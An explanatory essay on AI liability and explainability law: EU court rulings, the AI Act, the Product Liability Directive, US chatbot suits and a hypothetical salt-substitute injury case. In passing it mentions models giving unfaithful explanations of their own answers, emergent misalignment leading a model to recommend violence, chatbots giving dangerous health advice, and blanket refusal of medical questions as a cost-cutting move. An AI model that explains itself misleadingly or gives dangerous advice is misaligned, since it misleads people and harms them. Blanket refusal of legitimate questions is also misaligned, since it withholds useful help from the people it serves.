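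The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled yet either, but on 3 November 2026 it received advice in its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. They were hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. A detailed list of training sources could supply that kind of evidence. He added that EU law generally allows training under the data-mining exception, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

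In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) mainly advises on articles that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering. He thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Merely reporting the same facts does not infringe those rights. A court can decide such a case by comparing the answer with the article and checking how the chatbot got access, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Szpunar also discusses the trained model, but in the part he treats as hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views there are provisional.

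### Why the model gave a certain output

Copyright owners rarely need to know why a model produced an output, but people who are denied credit do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses only automated means to make an important decision about them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how an automated decision must be explained to the person it affects. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula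 or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand either.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a company calculates a score as

score = 0.03 × monthly income in euros − 25 × missed payments

and refuses anyone below 40. A woman who earns €2,000 and has missed one payment scores 60 − 25 = 35. The company could tell her that she would have been accepted without the missed payment, or with about €170 more a month. This is more useful to her than the formula, and it lets her object if she never missed a payment.

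Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company can't refuse disclosure on that ground alone. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it. Like the inspection of OpenAI's training data in *Tremblay*, this gives someone access without making the information public.

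Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system to make a decision. The right applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, if the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*, this one also covers decisions where a person made the final decision.

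Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed the chapter that defines and regulates these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't cover it. But the right depends on the postponed chapter, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

### Whether anyone could explain a language model's decision

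Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file and follows its recommendation to refuse the loan. The law requires the bank to disclose the principles it actually applied. Passing on the model's own explanation may not meet this requirement, because models' explanations of their answers often fail to reflect how they reached those answers, even when the explanations are plausible.

The bank could at least say which records the model received. Mahari and South, in *Transparency by Design for Large Language Models*, distinguish knowing which records a system used from knowing how it turned them into an output. Knowing which records it used is much easier when they are in the model's instructions instead of its training data. The applicant could then discover, for example, that her file included someone else's debts, but not whether those debts were the reason for the refusal.

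The bank can find that out by changing one detail at a time and running the model again. If the file has 20 details and the bank runs each changed version 50 times, to allow for randomness in the answers, it needs 1,000 runs. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 48 of 50 runs, but in only 6 of 50 when the bank removes a recent change of job. The bank can then tell the applicant that the change of job made the difference. It does not need the model's weights or training data to do this, and the explanation resembles the kind that the Court of Justice said might be enough.

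Knowing which details affected a decision is still less than knowing the principles behind it. Two details may matter only in combination, and testing all 190 pairs of the 20 details would take another 9,500 runs. A change of job may also affect the model's decision differently for another applicant. An innocent-looking detail can stand in for a forbidden one, such as a postcode that indicates a person's ethnic group. Yoo notes that publishing an algorithm won't reveal whether it relies on such proxies, and that an algorithm that openly uses race may do so to correct for bias in its data. To detect discrimination, someone would have to compare the model's decisions for many applicants.

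Tools that read activations don't yet solve this problem, since in Karvonen's tests they almost never connected the relevant part of a prompt with the resulting behaviour. So a bank can often say honestly what would have changed one decision, but not what general principles a language model follows. It could avoid the problem by having the model extract the facts from the file and using a simple formula like the one above to make the decision. The bank could then explain the decision fully, but it would still have to check that the model had extracted the facts correctly.

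### Whether the harm was foreseeable

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. This usually doesn't require predictive understanding, because it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A restaurant that leaves a wet floor unmarked is liable when a customer slips, even though it couldn't have known who would fall or when.

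Suppose a company's tests show that one in 100,000 of its chatbot's answers to health questions is dangerous, and people ask it 10 million such questions a day. The company should expect about 100 dangerous answers every day. It can't predict which ones, but it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee any injuries.

An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

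B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. If a second model that checks health answers would cost $5 million a year and prevent 20 injuries averaging $400,000 each, the expected loss is $8 million, and a careful company would use it. To apply the formula, the court needs to know how many injuries the check would prevent, which people can estimate by running the chatbot with and without it.

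Foreseeability is difficult to judge when a failure is new. Before researchers reported emergent misalignment, few developers would have expected training on insecure code to make a model recommend violence. A company could have argued then that the failure was unforeseeable, but that argument gets weaker with each published study. Yoo argues that developers must keep evaluating a system after its release because some problems appear only when many people use it. If courts come to regard this as part of reasonable care, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that it hadn't looked for the problem.

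### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people win compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. If a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data, the manufacturer must pay. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a rejected loan applicant can't use it.

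The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Three sets of rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
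- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
- Even after disclosure, proof may remain excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal connection or both if she shows that they are likely.

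The company can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's introductory notes, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

### A case about salt

Suppose that in March 2027 a man with kidney disease tells a newly released health chatbot about his condition and asks how to eat less salt. It recommends a salt substitute made from potassium chloride. The substitute is safe for most people, but failing kidneys may not remove the extra potassium. After using it for two weeks, he is in hospital with a dangerously irregular heartbeat.

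The company will probably argue first that he is suing over information, not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The notes to the new directive also say that information is not a product. The man can reply that he used a program that took in the details of his illness and generated advice for him, and that the program itself was unsafe. This seems the better argument, since a program that calculated the wrong insulin dose would surely count as defective software, but no court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot.

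His conversation with the chatbot and his blood tests should make the claim plausible. He can therefore ask for the company's safety tests, any complaints from other kidney patients, and access to the version of the model he used. If the company refuses to provide these despite the court's order, the court will presume that the chatbot is defective.

If the company complies, his expert can ask the same version the same question 200 times. Suppose 50 of the answers (25%) recommend the substitute without a warning, while the company's own records show that an earlier version did so only 2% of the time. These results make it likely that the product was defective, even though nobody can say what in the weights caused the change. If the court accepts that he can't reasonably prove more, it must presume the defect. Excess potassium is also a typical cause of an irregular heartbeat, so he has a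 good case for the presumption of causation.

The company could still win if it had shop receipts showing that he was already using the substitute before he asked. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but that defence would fail here because doctors know the risk and a simple test would have found the problem. The defence would be more likely to succeed if the failure had surprised the whole field, so injured people may be less likely to win under this rule where predictive understanding is weakest. EU countries can exclude the defence, at least for some kinds of product.

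If the company has replaced the model, his case also depends on whether it kept a copy of the old version. Without one, the expert can test only the replacement. A court might treat the missing version as a failure to disclose, but the directive requires companies to disclose only evidence at their disposal.

### Who must pay

If a start-up built a chatbot on another company's model, a person injured by the chatbot can sue the start-up as the manufacturer and, if a defect in the model caused the injury, the model's developer as the maker of a component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. People who develop free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

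Developers have tried to pass responsibility to users, so far with little success. OpenAI argued in Munich that the users who typed the requests were solely responsible for the lyrics, but the court held OpenAI responsible as the models' developer and provider, according to the law firm CMS. The London court rejected Getty's copyright claim but found that some generated images infringed its trade marks because they contained its watermarks. That court also held the provider liable, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the infringement is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against infringement.

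Defendants also cannot easily blame the AI system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger to whom the chatbot had given wrong information about refunds. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

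### American suits over chatbots

In the United States, the rules vary by state, and injured people often sue for both negligence and a defective product. The difference matters because someone suing for negligence must show that the developer was careless. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the case in May 2025, finding, among other things, that he had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and he couldn't show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The model was well known to invent things, which helped OpenAI because the journalist had reason to doubt what he read.

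In product-liability cases, claimants can focus on the product instead of the company's conduct. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

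The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI in California for negligence and defective design. They allege that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that ChatGPT continued the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he broke its terms of use. If the allegation is true, the company had a tool that predicted danger quite well, and the dispute is about what it should have done with the warnings.

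In many states, the claimant in a design case must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person can instead prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Like the EU directive, this rule places part of the burden of proof on the company, which knows more about the product. American claimants can rely on discovery, but they have no general equivalent of the EU presumption for cases that are too complex to prove.

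The arguments in all these suits are mostly about features that people can understand, such as age checks, warnings and rules for ending a conversation. A jury can decide whether a chatbot should stop talking to a child in crisis without knowing how the network generates text.

### Liability without understanding

The law has long assigned responsibility for things that nobody can predict. Under strict liability, if a tiger escapes from a private zoo and injures someone, the keeper normally has to pay, even if the cage was well built and no one can explain why the tiger attacked. Presumptions have a similar effect because they decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the cause of the man's injury remains uncertain, the old rule would leave him with the cost, while the new presumption may transfer it to the company.

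One objection is that compensating people doesn't make any model more predictable. The fact that an injured patient could sue doesn't help a nurse judge whether the model's next dosage is right. If she trusts the model because someone will pay for its mistakes, she is trusting the legal system and the company's ability to pay. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, compensation doesn't make her trust in the model's accuracy warranted, because it would still be available if the model got worse.

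Defenders of strict liability reply that it gives developers a reason to improve their models. Suppose a model injures ten people a year, at an average cost of €1 million per injury, and its developer could prevent half of these injuries by spending €3 million a year on research into the model's failures. If the developer has to pay for every injury, the research saves it €5 million a year in damages. Under negligence rules, it might pay nothing if a court considered its existing precautions reasonable, and few courts would call a company careless for not doing enough interpretability research. Strict liability rewards any precaution that works, including ones a court would never have thought of.

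Shifting the burden of proof to developers gives them another reason to study their models and keep records. A developer that has kept its old versions, tests and training records can rebut a mistaken presumption that it caused an injury, while one that knows little about its own model may have to pay for injuries it didn't cause. Under negligence rules, a developer might be tempted to avoid looking for dangers, because its findings could later prove that it knew of them. It has less reason to avoid looking if it must pay whether or not it knew.

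The incentive weakens when injured people don't sue or don't win. If only one in three of those injured gets compensation, the research saves the developer about €1.7 million and is no longer worth its cost. Many people will never discover that a chatbot's answer harmed them. A developer can also reduce its costs without understanding the model better, for instance by refusing all questions about medicine. This would prevent the man's injury but withhold good advice from everyone else. Developers can also buy insurance, which weakens the incentive unless the insurer charges more for models with unpredictable failures. To do that, the insurer would need a way to measure these failures, such as the validity predictors described earlier.

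Liability is weakest against rare disasters. A company worth €10 billion can't pay for €100 billion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the other €90 billion, and no court can order compensation until the harm has happened. Someone therefore has to judge the model for such risks before its release.
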